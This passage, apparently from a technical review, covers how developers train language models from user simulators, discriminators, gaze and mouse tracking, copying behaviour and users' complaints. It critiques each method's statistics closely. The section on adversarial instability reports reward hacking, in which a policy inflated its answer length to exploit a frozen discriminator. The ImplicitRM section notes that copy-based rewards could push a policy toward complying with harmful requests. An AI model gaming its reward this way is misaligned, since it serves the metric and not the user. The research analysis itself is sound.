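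$$r_t = \log\frac{p_{\text{real}}(u_t\mid \text{history})}{p_{\text{sim}}(u_t\mid \text{history})}.$$

Suppose that, at some point in a conversation, real users write "idk" 10% of the time and the simulator 2%. The reward for that message is $\ln(10/2) \approx 1.61$. If real users write "Thank you, that makes sense" 5% of the time and the simulator 20%, the reward is $\ln(5/20) \approx -1.39$. The simulator therefore learns to give vague or grateful replies about as often as real users do.

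Zhu and colleagues turn these rewards into training pairs. At the messages with the highest and lowest rewards, the simulator writes eight alternatives for the discriminator to score. The best and worst become the preferred and rejected responses for DPO, but only if the best has a positive reward and the worst a negative one. Without this filter, some pairs would train the simulator to produce the less artificial of two artificial messages. After the update, they train a new discriminator using only sessions from the latest simulator, then repeat the cycle. A round takes about 2.5 hours on one GPU, compared with 55 hours for the supervised stage.

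The goal is for the discriminator to do no better than chance, or 50% accuracy. The researchers ran three rounds but give no rule for when to stop.

### How closely simulated failures matched real ones

The researchers report that the discriminator went from near-perfect detection to near-random performance over the three rounds, but "near-random" fits the start of a session much better than the rest. Even in two rounds with some of the best results, accuracy was about 53% after the first user message, 67–70% after the fifth and 87–90% after the twenty-fifth. Over all messages, it was 74% in one round and 76.5% in the other. Accuracy rises because a single message contains little evidence and habits become visible over a long conversation.

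Four people also tried to pick the real session from pairs of one real and one simulated session. They chose wrongly 33% of the time before the adversarial rounds and 45% after the third round, while random guessing would give 50%. With 100 judgements per simulator, a gap this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the judgements were independent.

For a developer, whether simulated users run into the same problems as real ones matters more than whether they pass for human. To measure this, the researchers had GPT-5 read whole sessions and flag the chatbot's failures from a list of more than 35 kinds, including dismissive language, repeated questions and invented facts about the user. They compared failure rates in simulated and real sessions across 14 versions of the chatbot, and compared the mix of failures using the KL divergence, which is zero when both mixes are the same.

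| Simulated user | Judges chose wrongly | Correlation with real failure rates | Divergence in kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a prompt | Not tested | 0.48 | 1.57 |
| Supervised training only | 33% | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| DIAL, round 1 | 36% | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| DIAL, round 2 | 44% | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| DIAL, round 3 | 45% | 0.78 | 0.15 |

Models that were only prompted to act as users agreed with the chatbot too often, and GPT-4o almost never became aggressive towards it. This hides failures, because several items on the list count only if the user reacts. For example, a circular conversation counts only if the user shows frustration, and an invented fact only if the user objects to it. Failures therefore occurred in only 0.98–2.54% of chatbot messages with the prompted models, compared with 3.02% with real users and 3.07% with the simulator from round 2.

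The trend in the table is encouraging, but 14 chatbots are a small sample. The 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.82 runs from about 0.51 to 0.94, which includes the 0.53 that the simulator had before any adversarial training. The failure counts are also uncertain. A human annotator who checked 100 real sessions agreed with only 45% of the failures that GPT-5 had flagged, although GPT-5 had missed just 14% of those the annotator found. Since GPT-5 graded both the real and the simulated sessions, the high correlation means that the simulator predicts what GPT-5 will flag, and a person might not count more than half of that as failure.

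### Rewarding an assistant for resembling demonstrations

Developers can also use a discriminator to train the assistant's side of the conversation if they have examples of good answers, as Wiliński and colleagues did. Their demonstrations came from GPT-5.1 and, in one experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2, although their paper's title refers to imitating humans. The results therefore don't show how well the method would work with human writing.

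Their method, PARED, doesn't show the discriminator the text. It reduces each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ to eight numbers, $\phi(x,y)$: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the shares of five topics, and the length. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log D(\phi(x,y))\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

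where $D$ is the estimated probability that an answer is a demonstration. An answer with $D = 0.8$ earns $-0.22$ and one with $D = 0.3$ earns $-1.20$. Since the regression has one coefficient per term, developers can read off which properties it rewards.

The same question may call for different answers to an adult and a child. PARED therefore fits a separate discriminator to each audience's demonstrations, while a single policy receives the audience as part of its input. The discriminators can then favour longer answers for one audience and shorter answers for the other, without anyone setting the weights by hand. The audience must be known in advance, because PARED does not infer who is asking or what an individual prefers.

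An AI judge compared the trained models with the original 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B. These are the win rates, with ties left out:

| Training on 4,000 demonstrations | Adults | Children | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 71.9% | 85.8% | 79.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 75.9% | 87.9% | 82.0% |
| SFT, then reward for helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 68.6% | 79.0% | 73.8% |
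| SFT, then PARED | 80.1% | 91.5% | 85.8% |

The third row is the most informative comparison. It uses the same two quality scores as PARED but maximises them, and the model got worse than it was after fine-tuning. Demonstrations evidently contain information about how much of each property is appropriate. The result did not carry over to Gemma 3-4B, where maximising the two scores after fine-tuning gave a win rate of 75.9%, compared with 61.8% for PARED. PARED also did not replace fine-tuning on the original 4,000 demonstrations, since Qwen reached 72.1% with PARED alone.

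It is also unclear why PARED helped. When training started from the original Qwen model, the distribution of the eight features moved closer to that of the demonstrations, as the theory predicts. In the reported runs that started from the fine-tuned model, it moved further away. The best win rate came from a run that started from a fine-tuned model, so closer imitation of the features doesn't explain it. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on one AI judge, which may favour a certain style or length, and that their confidence intervals do not cover variation between training runs. They tested two model families and only one set of features.

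### Why adversarial training is unstable

In adversarial training, every improvement by one network changes the other's task, whereas ordinary training has a fixed target that a model can approach in small steps. For example, if a simulated user writes "Thank you, that makes sense" 20% of the time and real users write it 5% of the time, the discriminator penalises the phrase and the simulator uses it less. If the update is too large and the frequency falls to 1%, an updated discriminator will treat the phrase as a sign of a real person and reward it with $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$. The next update may then make the phrase too frequent again. The reward gives the direction of the update, but the right step size depends on how quickly the discriminator catches up.

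DIAL showed mild swings of this kind. The ratio of distinct words to all words in a session rose from 0.38 to 0.47 in the first round, fell to 0.44 in the second and rose to 0.46 in the third, compared with 0.48 for real users. An imbalance between the networks causes a different problem. If the discriminator recognises every simulated message with certainty, all eight alternatives may look equally fake and none passes the filter, whereas if it cannot recognise any, its preferences are noise.

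One way to avoid the moving target is to keep the discriminator fixed. Hao Sun and Mihaela van der Schaar did this in 2024 with Inverse-RLignment, an early attempt to derive a reward for language models from demonstrations. According to Wiliński and colleagues, the theory called for alternating updates to the discriminator and the policy, but the experiments avoided them. Sun and van der Schaar fine-tuned a model on demonstrations and trained a discriminator to tell its answers from the original model's. Because both sets of answers came from versions of the same model, the discriminator was less likely to pick up irrelevant differences between their sources. They used it only to choose the best of several answers from the fine-tuned model. This is stable because no model is trained against the discriminator, but the result can't be better than the best answer the fine-tuned model produces.

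Training a policy against a fixed discriminator removes that ceiling and brings back reward hacking. Wiliński and colleagues froze PARED's discriminator after it had learned that demonstrations tended to be longer than the policy's answers. The policy's mean answer length then rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator scored the demonstration above the policy's answer in only about 8% of random pairs. With regular refitting, answers stayed near 648 tokens. The policy's win rate was 58.1% with the frozen discriminator, nearly 28 points lower than with refitting.

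With length removed from the features, the frozen discriminator did almost as well as the refitted one, at 83.7% and 84.6%. A fixed discriminator can therefore work if it has no weakness that the policy can exploit, but developers would have to find such weaknesses beforehand, whereas refitting corrects them as they appear. PARED's refitting caused no instability in the reported runs, possibly because a logistic regression has a single best fit that each refit can find. However, this simple discriminator uses only eight features, so a false claim in an answer would affect its output only if the claim changed the helpfulness or harmlessness score.

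DIAL keeps the discriminator fixed within each round and replaces it between rounds. Zhu and colleagues argue that this prevents reward hacking, because DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and cannot keep searching for responses with higher scores. This at least reduces the opportunity for reward hacking, but the pairs still reflect any mistakes the discriminator made when scoring them.

### What a realistic simulated user can contribute

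Simulated users are most clearly useful for testing. A developer can test a new version of a mental health chatbot on a thousand simulated people in distress without risking harm to anyone. The developer can also test two versions on the same user in the same situation, which is impossible with real people because they remember the first conversation.

Training on simulated conversations is harder to justify so far. Zhu and colleagues tried to reduce failures in three chatbots by applying DPO to data generated with their simulator. With real users, the first chatbot's failure rate rose from 2.71% to 3.56%. The second's rose from 2.32% to 2.64% and the third's fell from 1.54% to 1.42%, but both changes were small enough to be chance. They count this as a success for simulation, because the simulated tests had also shown that the training didn't work. They write that the simulated and real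 changes went in the same direction for all three chatbots, but the simulation showed a significant increase in failures for the third, whose failure rate fell with real users. The tests also used the simulator from before the adversarial rounds, so they provide no evidence about DIAL. The researchers leave using the simulator as an environment for reinforcement learning to future work.

The simulator learned from people who chose Ash and agreed to share their conversations, so even a perfect imitation of them may misrepresent people who would never do either. It also learned how they react to the chatbots that Slingshot AI had already deployed. Each simulation uses a summary of a real session, which helps to make it realistic. But a better chatbot might have led the same person to talk about something else, and a simulated user who follows the old summary could make that improvement hard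 to see.

The largest gap in the data is users who leave without saying why. DIAL's discriminator scores messages, so it has nothing to score when someone closes the app in frustration. If they never return, the log also lacks the later conversations in which they might have explained what went wrong. A simulator trained on these data can learn how dissatisfied users complain, but not what the silent ones thought.

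## Reward models from clicks, copies, mouse movement and gaze

A chatbot website can record users' scrolling, mouse movements, pauses and any text they copy, even if they leave without giving feedback. Chang and colleagues tested how well mouse and eye movements reveal which of two answers someone prefers. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang and colleagues tried to estimate how many users liked an answer among those who read it but copied nothing.

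### Recording how people read answers

Chang and colleagues built a website on which workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, asked chatbots about Wikipedia topics of their choice. The resulting dataset, IFLLM, covers 1,336 questions from 59 workers. For 695 of the questions, the worker saw answers from two models side by side and marked the better one. For the other 641, the worker saw one answer, rated it from 1 to 5 and compared it with the previous answer. Workers had to finish these judgements before asking the next question.

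About ten times a second, the site recorded which character of the answer the mouse was on and which one the worker seemed to be looking at. The program WebGazer estimated gaze from an ordinary webcam. To calibrate it, workers clicked buttons around the screen while looking at them, and those who scored below 70% accuracy could not continue. The workers had agreed to the tracking, though the researchers warn that companies might track people this way without consent.

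Most workers paid more attention to the beginning of an answer than to the rest. They finished short answers quickly and reread them, but lingered near the top of long ones. Some barely read at all. The mouse followed the eyes closely in medium and long answers, where workers had to point at the text box to scroll, but only weakly in short ones. Latifzadeh, Gwizdka and Leiva (2025) write in *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements* that researchers have long considered the mouse a fairly reasonable proxy for gaze on search results pages.

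In IFLLM, however, the instructions encouraged workers to move the mouse to where they were looking. Ordinary users get no such instruction, so their mouse movements probably reveal less about what they read.

### Predicting which answer a worker preferred

The researchers trained a random forest on well over a hundred features computed from the recordings, such as how far into each answer the worker got, how the worker divided time between the two answers, and the average reading position in each of 20 equal stretches of time. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which picks an answer through a series of simple tests, such as whether the worker got past character 900 of the left answer. The training targets were the workers' own choices, so the method still needs some curated preference labels to begin with.

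The researchers measured accuracy with five-fold cross-validation. They split the 695 pairs into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part.

| Reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, text only, no training on these data | 53.0% |
| ModernBERT (a small language model), text only | 55.5% |
| ModernBERT, text and behaviour | 59.0% |
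| Random forest, all features | 60.7% |
| Random forest, selected features without the mouse | 60.9% |
| Random forest, selected features without gaze | 62.7% |
| Random forest, selected features | 64.2% |

The text-only models did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the answers lacking obvious errors, at least to workers who didn't know the topics well. Behavioural data helped because people tend to read further into the answer they like and spend longer on it.

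An accuracy of 64.2% means that the forest was right about 446 of the 695 pairs. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.642 \times 0.358}{695}} \approx 0.018,$$

and the 95% confidence interval would run from 60.6% to 67.7%. The same calculation for the text-only ModernBERT gives 51.8% to 59.2%, so luck in the choice of pairs is unlikely to explain the whole difference. It could easily explain the gap between the last two rows, which comes to about ten pairs, so the data do not establish that gaze adds anything to the mouse. The researchers print a smaller error of about 1 point for the 64.2%, but this measures only how much the result varied between the five parts. The real uncertainty is larger than either figure, because the pairs are not independent. Just 27 people did 80% of the work, and the paper reports no test on workers whom the forest had not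 seen in training.

The feature selection also inflates the result. The researchers trained a forest on all the data, kept the 50 features with the most weight, and only then ran the cross-validation, so the test pairs had already influenced which features the forest could use. The selection is likely to keep a feature that matches workers' choices in these 695 pairs by chance, and that feature will then seem to predict the same pairs. The appendix lists the selection settings but mentions no separate selection for each cross-validation fold. The forest with all features avoids this problem, and its lead over the text-only ModernBERT is 5 points instead of 9. Some of the 4-point difference may be a real improvement from discarding useless features, but measuring how much would require new data.

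The researchers also report no random forest trained only on the lengths of the question and answers. Without that control, it is unclear how much of the difference between the forest and the text-only ModernBERT comes from the behavioural features and how much from the kind of model, since random forests often do well on small datasets. Adding the behavioural features to ModernBERT raised its accuracy by 3.5 points, although a language model may not make good use of dozens of measurements presented as text.

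Having to choose an answer probably affected how people read, since someone who must pick the better of two answers has a reason to read both, while someone who only wants information may stop at the first useful sentence. Most chatbots show only one answer, so the trials with one answer are closer to ordinary use. In those trials, the forest's predictions explained only about 5% of the variation in workers' ratings. Chang and colleagues point out that some workers rate more generously than others and that few changed their rating within a session. The forest did better at predicting whether a worker preferred the current answer to the previous one, with 62.9% accuracy on 248 examples. Workers preferred the current answer 70% of the time, so the researchers balanced these examples to prevent the forest from scoring well by always choosing it.

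### Training language models on the predictions

Chang and colleagues next used the predicted preferences as labels for DPO. They fine-tuned eight small models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters each, on the chatbots' answers, then trained them with a variant of DPO that gives more weight to pairs for which the reward model's predictions are more confident. Because DPO's loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers, training often made both less probable, so they added a term that keeps the preferred answer probable.

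GPT-4.1-mini scored answers to 300 test questions from 1 to 10, before and after DPO. The average score rose by 0.12 points with labels from the text-only ModernBERT and by 0.35 with labels from the forest that used mouse data but not gaze. The answers became about 11% shorter, so the higher scores were not simply due to length. Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

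However, the forest that had reached 64.2% accuracy produced a gain of only 0.19. The abstract gives its accuracy and the near tripling of the gain in one sentence, but they belong to different reward models. Chang and colleagues suspect that the more accurate forest overfitted to noise in the gaze data. The ranking might also change with another set of workers, since all eight language models learned from the same small set of pairs and the standard errors do not cover this variation.

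Training on the workers' own choices raised the score by only 0.11, which is odd because the forest was trained to predict these choices and got more than a third of them wrong. The researchers say they used ordinary DPO for the workers' choices because these come without a degree of confidence. Since the training method changed along with the labels, the comparison doesn't show that mouse movements are better evidence of what people want than their stated choices.

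A small human evaluation supports the use of behaviour. Workers compared the answers that Llama 3.2 3B, one of the eight models, gave to 30 prompts before and after training. When the model was trained with the forest that used both signals, they preferred the new answer in 50% of cases and the old one in 37%. With the text-only reward model, they preferred the new answer in 29% and the old one in 48%. The evaluation did not include the forest without gaze, which had produced the best result, a gain of 0.35.

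The forest is also limited because it takes behaviour as an input, which more data would not change. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that users would therefore have to read the new answers in each round of RLHF before the forest could score them. A reward model can avoid this by reading only the text and using behaviour as the training target, as Baidu's behaviour classifier did. But it then has to learn from the many answers to which users showed no reaction.

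### Why an uncopied answer is ambiguous

A developer could train a reward model on a log of copied and uncopied answers. If copying means approval, the log contains answers that people liked but none that they certainly disliked. The naive method, as Wang and colleagues call it, treats every uncopied answer as disliked, including those that people liked.

The error matters more because the propensity to copy a liked answer varies. Suppose users like 60% of a chatbot's factual answers and 60% of its conversational ones, but copy 80% of the factual answers they like and only 20% of the conversational ones. They then copy 48% of all factual answers and 12% of all conversational ones. The naive method would score factual answers four times as high, although users like both kinds equally. This is selection bias, because the data capture a larger share of users' approval for some kinds of answers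 than for others.

Recommender systems have the same problem, and a standard remedy is inverse propensity scoring, which divides each observed reaction by the probability of observing it. In the example, each copy of a factual answer would count $1/0.8 = 1.25$ times and each copy of a conversational answer $1/0.2 = 5$ times. Among 100 answers of each kind, the 48 factual copies and the 12 conversational copies would both count as 60, the number that users liked. However, rare reactions get very large weights. If people copied only 1% of the poems they liked, a single copied poem would count 100 times, and the estimate would depend on a few events.

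This remedy also requires knowing the propensities. In *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025), the propensity is the probability that the system showed an item to a user, which a platform can log because it decides what to show. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) defines it as the probability of observing an interaction with an item that interests the user, and estimates it from the item's popularity. A chatbot has no log of how inclined its users were to copy, and popularity can't be measured for an answer written once for one person.

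### Four hidden groups

Wang and colleagues, most of whom work for the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, therefore try to estimate preference and propensity together. Their method, ImplicitRM, starts from a simple model of copying:

$$Y = Y^* \times T.$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the user copied the answer, $Y^*$ is 1 if the user liked it, and $T$ is 1 if the user was inclined to act on liking an answer. A copy requires both $Y^*$ and $T$ to be 1, so every copied answer is in the "liked and active" group. An uncopied answer could be in any of the other three groups, and the log doesn't show which.

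Let $q$ be the estimated probability that people like an answer and $p$ the estimated propensity. The researchers assume that, for a given prompt and answer, liking and the inclination to act are independent. The probability of a copy is then $qp$ and the probability of no copy is $1-qp$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the user liked an uncopied answer is

$$P(\text{liked}\mid\text{not copied}) = \frac{q(1-p)}{1-qp}.$$

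For an answer with a 0.6 chance of being liked, where users copy 20% of what they like, this is $0.48/0.88 \approx 0.55$. Where they copy 80%, it is $0.12/0.52 \approx 0.23$. Silence is stronger evidence of dislike where people usually copy what they like. The other groups follow in the same way:

| Possible group of an uncopied answer | Users copy 20% of what they like | Users copy 80% of what they like |
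|---|---|---|
| Liked, but the user was passive | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Disliked, and the user was active | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Disliked, and the user was passive | 0.36 | 0.15 |

Two small neural networks produce the estimates. Both read the same representation of the prompt and answer from a larger language model, whose weights do not change. One network outputs $q$ and becomes the reward model, and the other outputs $p$. Let $w_i$ be the probability that the user liked answer $i$ given whether they copied it, and $v_i$ the probability that the user was active. Both are 1 for a copied answer. For an uncopied one, $w_i$ is the first row of the table and $v_i$ the second. The two losses are

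$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[w_i\log q_i + (1-w_i)\log(1-q_i)\big],$$

$$L_{\text{prop}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[v_i\log p_i + (1-v_i)\log(1-p_i)\big].$$

An uncopied conversational answer thus counts as 55% liked and 45% disliked, whereas the naive method counts it as entirely disliked. After each update to the networks, the method recalculates the group probabilities and uses them as the new targets. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) had already used a procedure of this type, expectation–maximisation, for data in which only some positive examples are labelled and the chance of being labelled varies.

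### Copies reveal only a product

Wang and colleagues prove that their preference loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss they would get if they could see what every user liked. But they assume that the group probabilities are already correct. The method calculates those probabilities from its own estimates of $q$ and $p$, and the theorem does not show that training will make those estimates correct.

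A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose users copy a share $c$ of a certain kind of answer. Averaged over copied and uncopied answers, the new target for $q$ is

$$c + (1-c)\,\frac{q(1-p)}{1-qp}.$$

If $qp = c$, the fraction's denominator cancels and the target becomes $c + q - qp = q$. The estimate therefore stays where it is whenever $qp$ equals the copying rate, whatever the two factors are. With a copying rate of 12%, the method can't distinguish between people liking 60% of answers and copying 20% of those, liking 20% and copying 60% of those, and liking every answer and copying 12%.

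The final estimates therefore depend on the starting values. The formula implies that the ratio $(1-q)/(1-p)$ stays the same if each update moves both estimates fully to their new targets. Starting from $q = 0.6$ and $p = 0.5$, they end at about 0.43 and 0.28. Starting from 0.5 and 0.5, they remain equal and end at $\sqrt{0.12} \approx 0.35$. In practice, the networks take smaller steps and share information between answers, but the data still give no reason to prefer one split to another.

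An equal split would remove only part of the selection bias. In the earlier example, people liked 60% of both factual and conversational answers. If both networks began at 0.5, the reward would be $\sqrt{0.48} \approx 0.69$ for factual answers and 0.35 for conversational ones. This two-to-one ratio is better than the naive method's four to one, but it still penalises conversational answers because people copy them less often.

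Nothing in the published description reliably breaks the symmetry. The two networks have the same layers, inputs and learning rate, and exchanging $q$ with $p$ exchanges the two losses. Random starting weights make the networks slightly different, but which one starts higher is also random. The pseudocode lists the action indicator $T$ as an input, and knowing it would solve the problem, but no later step uses it. Real logs wouldn't contain $T$ for uncopied answers anyway, so the developer can't tell which of those answers came from active users and were therefore disliked.

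### Assumptions that would separate liking from copying

Statisticians have long known this difficulty from work on positive and unlabelled data. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) notes that when few examples are labelled, positives may be rare or labelling may be rare, and it is impossible to tell which from the data alone. *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (2023) estimates both probabilities together, as ImplicitRM does, and reports results at least as good as those of rival methods on 20 datasets. Joint estimation can evidently be useful in practice, but it needs some further restriction for the estimates to have their intended meaning.

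Search engines face a similar problem, because clicks depend on both a page's relevance and its position. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) calls a model identifiable if different parameter values always predict different data. The models it examines add a relevance score to a position score to predict clicks, so raising all relevance scores and lowering all position scores by the same amount changes no prediction. It also notes that clicks cannot separate relevance from position if each page appears at only one position for a given query, which a search engine can fix by moving pages around. *Identifiability Matters* (2023) gives a more general condition, that the data must form a connected graph, and suggests creating missing connections by intervention or merging nodes. A chatbot's answer usually appears once, to one person, so these connections are mostly missing.

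Another option, proposed in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018), is to let the propensity depend on only some of an example's attributes and assume that, for every combination of these attributes, some examples are certain to be positive. For a chatbot, the developer could give the propensity network only the prompt as input and assume that every kind of request has some answers that everybody likes. If users copy the best factual answers 80% of the time and the best conversational ones 20% of the time, those rates are the propensities for the two kinds of request.

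This would put different kinds of request on the same scale, but RLHF mainly depends on ranking answers to the same prompt. If the propensity depends only on the prompt, it multiplies the copying rates of all those answers by the same factor, so even the naive method would rank them correctly with enough data. The selection bias that could mislead a policy comes from differences between answers. Users are likely to copy a block of code, but they can remember a one-sentence answer without copying it. A policy trained on copies could learn to write things worth pasting even when a sentence would do, and a propensity estimated from the prompt alone would not correct for this.

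A developer could get the missing information by asking a random sample of users who copied nothing whether the answer was good. If users like 60% of answers and copy 20% of those, about 55% of the users who copied nothing liked what they read. If users like 20% and copy 60% of those, only 9% did. A small sample would therefore distinguish the two cases, provided that most of those asked replied. The developer could ask separately about answers with and without code. This requires some of the explicit feedback that implicit feedback was supposed to replace, but far less than labelling every answer.

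### Results with simulated copying

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on simulated rather than real copying. They converted the explicit labels in three datasets, HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, to liked or disliked, then simulated which answers users would copy. They hid the original labels during training and used them for testing. This let them check the estimates, which would not be possible with real logs, but the results depend on how realistic the simulation is.

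The main measure was $R^2$, the share of the variation in true preferences that the predictions explain.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best competing method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM had the highest $R^2$ on all three datasets, and its advantage over the naive method was largest when users copied few of the answers they liked. The paper gives no error margins for these figures. SelectMix had a lower mean absolute error than ImplicitRM on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. By default, the two networks were built on a reward model that had already been trained to distinguish good answers from bad, but ImplicitRM also beat the naive method when built on ordinary Qwen3 and LLaMA2 models.

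The simulation leaves out the selection bias that ImplicitRM is meant to correct. According to the appendix, a simulated user always acts on a liked answer and acts on a disliked one half the time. Users never copy disliked answers, so how often they act on them doesn't affect the log. The researchers then hide a random share of the copies to make them rarer. Every liked answer therefore has the same chance of being logged as copied, whether it contains code, facts or small talk. The simulation tests whether ImplicitRM can handle missing negatives, but not whether it can separate preference from a propensity to act that varies with the answer.

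Even an equal split between preference and propensity would score well under these conditions. Suppose users like half the answers, which half is perfectly predictable from the text, and users copy half of what they like. The naive method predicts 0.5 for every liked answer and 0 for the rest, which gives an $R^2$ of 0.50. An equal split predicts $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$ for the liked answers and reaches 0.83 without identifying the propensity. The reported values for PKU-SafeRLHF, 0.55 and 0.79, are close to these. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since other copying rates would give other numbers, but the example shows that a high $R^2$ doesn't prove that the method found the correct split.

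Wang and colleagues froze the propensity network in an ablation, and the $R^2$ on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.79 to 0.65. They take the drop as evidence that modelling the propensity matters, and conclude that propensities differ between answers. In their simulation, however, every liked answer has the same propensity, so the drop more likely came from freezing the network at a wrong value.

They also used the reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to align two policies, with 7 and 4 billion parameters. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the policy write several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged whether the policies responded safely to harmful requests. On HarmBench, a collection of such requests, the larger policy responded safely to 83.8% when trained with the naive reward model, 90.6% with the best competitor and 92.6% with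 ImplicitRM. On WildGuardMix, the shares were 76.5%, 84.1% and 88.3%. The pattern was the same for the smaller policy. These figures measure only safety, and a refusal always counts as safe. The researchers do not report how often the policies refused harmless requests, or how safe they were before this training.

Safety is also a strange test for a method based on copying. The simulated users "copy" an answer when the dataset rates it as less harmful, but a real person who asks how to hide malware from antivirus software would presumably copy working instructions. The same procedure, applied to logs from such users, would reward the policy for complying with harmful requests.

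## Preference pairs mined from users' follow-up messages

Users who write back often explain what was wrong with an answer, whereas copying an answer doesn't show what they liked about it. To build DPO pairs from these follow-up messages, developers have to find the ones that express dissatisfaction and get a better answer from another source.

### Detecting dissatisfaction

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, mined an edition of WildChat with one million conversations, of which 148,715 include a follow-up message. To identify dissatisfaction, they adapted a list from SPUR, a method in which GPT-4 reads conversations that users have rated thumbs up or down and writes down what distinguishes satisfied users from dissatisfied ones. The list has nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks and praise, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as pointing out a factual error or asking for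 a revision. It is therefore based on ratings that users volunteered, although GPT-4 then applies it to users who gave no rating.

GPT-4 labelled every user message and found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. As a check, four annotators labelled 50 conversations. They agreed with 83% of GPT-4's dissatisfaction labels, but GPT-4 missed more than half of the dissatisfied messages they found. These figures, together with GPT-4's overall accuracy of 82%, imply that about 30% of the messages in the sample expressed dissatisfaction. In the whole corpus, GPT-4 flagged only 4%. The sample evidently contained unusually many complaints, and false alarms usually make up a larger share of detections when complaints are rarer, so the 83% may be too high for the full dataset.

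Other detectors do no better. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi annotated every user message in about a hundred conversations and found that more than half of the later messages contained feedback. With their improved instructions, GPT-4o-mini detected 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of its detections were correct. It did much better on short excerpts in which the last message always contained feedback, but real logs aren't selected that way. Missed complaints are a problem mainly if they differ from the detected ones, and they probably do, since a blunt complaint is easier to recognise than a polite hint.

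### From a complaint to a training pair

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT how to get red wine out of a white shirt and receives three paragraphs about how wine binds to cotton. The user replies: "I just need the steps, and I only have what's in a normal kitchen." WildFeedback turns this exchange into a training pair as follows:

1. GPT-4 labels the reply as dissatisfied, because it asks for a revision and objects to the style.
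2. GPT-4 summarises the user's wishes, for instance that the user prefers short steps and household ingredients.
3. The conversation up to the unsatisfactory answer becomes the prompt. Here that is only the original question.
4. The three paragraphs become the rejected answer.
5. GPT-4 answers the original question again, with the summarised wishes and a request to be safe in its instructions. Its list of steps with salt and washing-up liquid becomes the preferred answer.

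This procedure yielded 20,281 pairs. The researchers also made a version for each of the three small models they wanted to train. In these versions, the small model wrote both answers, the rejected one from the question alone and the preferred one with the user's wishes in its instructions. Small models often failed to follow the wishes, so GPT-4 compared the two answers and discarded pairs in which the preferred one wasn't better. This left between 9,194 and 11,509 pairs per model.

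DRIFT, by Wang and colleagues, starts from the same labelled conversations and also uses the three paragraphs as the rejected answer. The model being trained generates the preferred answer from the whole exchange, including the complaint, and an instruction to improve on the earlier answer. It generates a new preferred answer in each round.

| Part of the pair | WildFeedback with GPT-4's answers | WildFeedback with the model's own answers | DRIFT |
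|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | User's request and any earlier chat | The same | The same |
| Evidence of a problem | User's reply, as read by GPT-4 | The same | The same |
| Rejected answer | ChatGPT, from the log | Model in training | ChatGPT, from the log |
| Preferred answer | GPT-4, given the user's wishes | Model in training, given the user's wishes | Model in training, given the complaint |
| Check that the preferred answer is better | None | GPT-4 | None |

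The user writes the request and the complaint, and language models generate everything else, so Shi and colleagues call their pairs "semi-synthetic". The method replaces the annotator who compares two answers, but it still depends on GPT-4 to detect and summarise the complaint. In the version that uses the model's own answers, GPT-4 also selects which pairs to keep, and that selection is a curated preference label from an AI judge.

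In a sample of 500 pairs, GPT-4 was given the users' wishes and still favoured the answer labelled as preferred only a little over 70% of the time when GPT-4 had written that answer. The researchers still kept all of those pairs.

### What WildFeedback's gains owe to users

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on the preferred answers and then applied DPO to the pairs. For comparison, they did the same with prompts from UltraFeedback, for which GPT-4 chose the preferred answer from several new ones without any user's opinion. The table gives win rates, corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4's.

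| Training data | Phi 3 | LLaMA 3 | Qwen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.3% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-4's answers | 32.5% | 32.2% | 40.6% |
| WildFeedback, GPT-4's answers | 34.9% | 34.2% | 39.4% |
| UltraFeedback, model's own answers | 27.2% | 28.8% | 38.3% |
| WildFeedback, model's own answers | 29.0% | 30.1% | 42.6% |

WildFeedback outperformed UltraFeedback in five of the six comparisons, by 1.3 to 4.3 points. But UltraFeedback also raised the win rates, by 2.9 to 11.9 points, so most of the improvement was possible without any complaints from users. The remaining advantage may come from WildChat's prompts, which real people wrote for their own purposes, rather than from what those people said about the answers. Separating the two effects would have required new answers to the same WildChat prompts, written without knowledge of the complaints.

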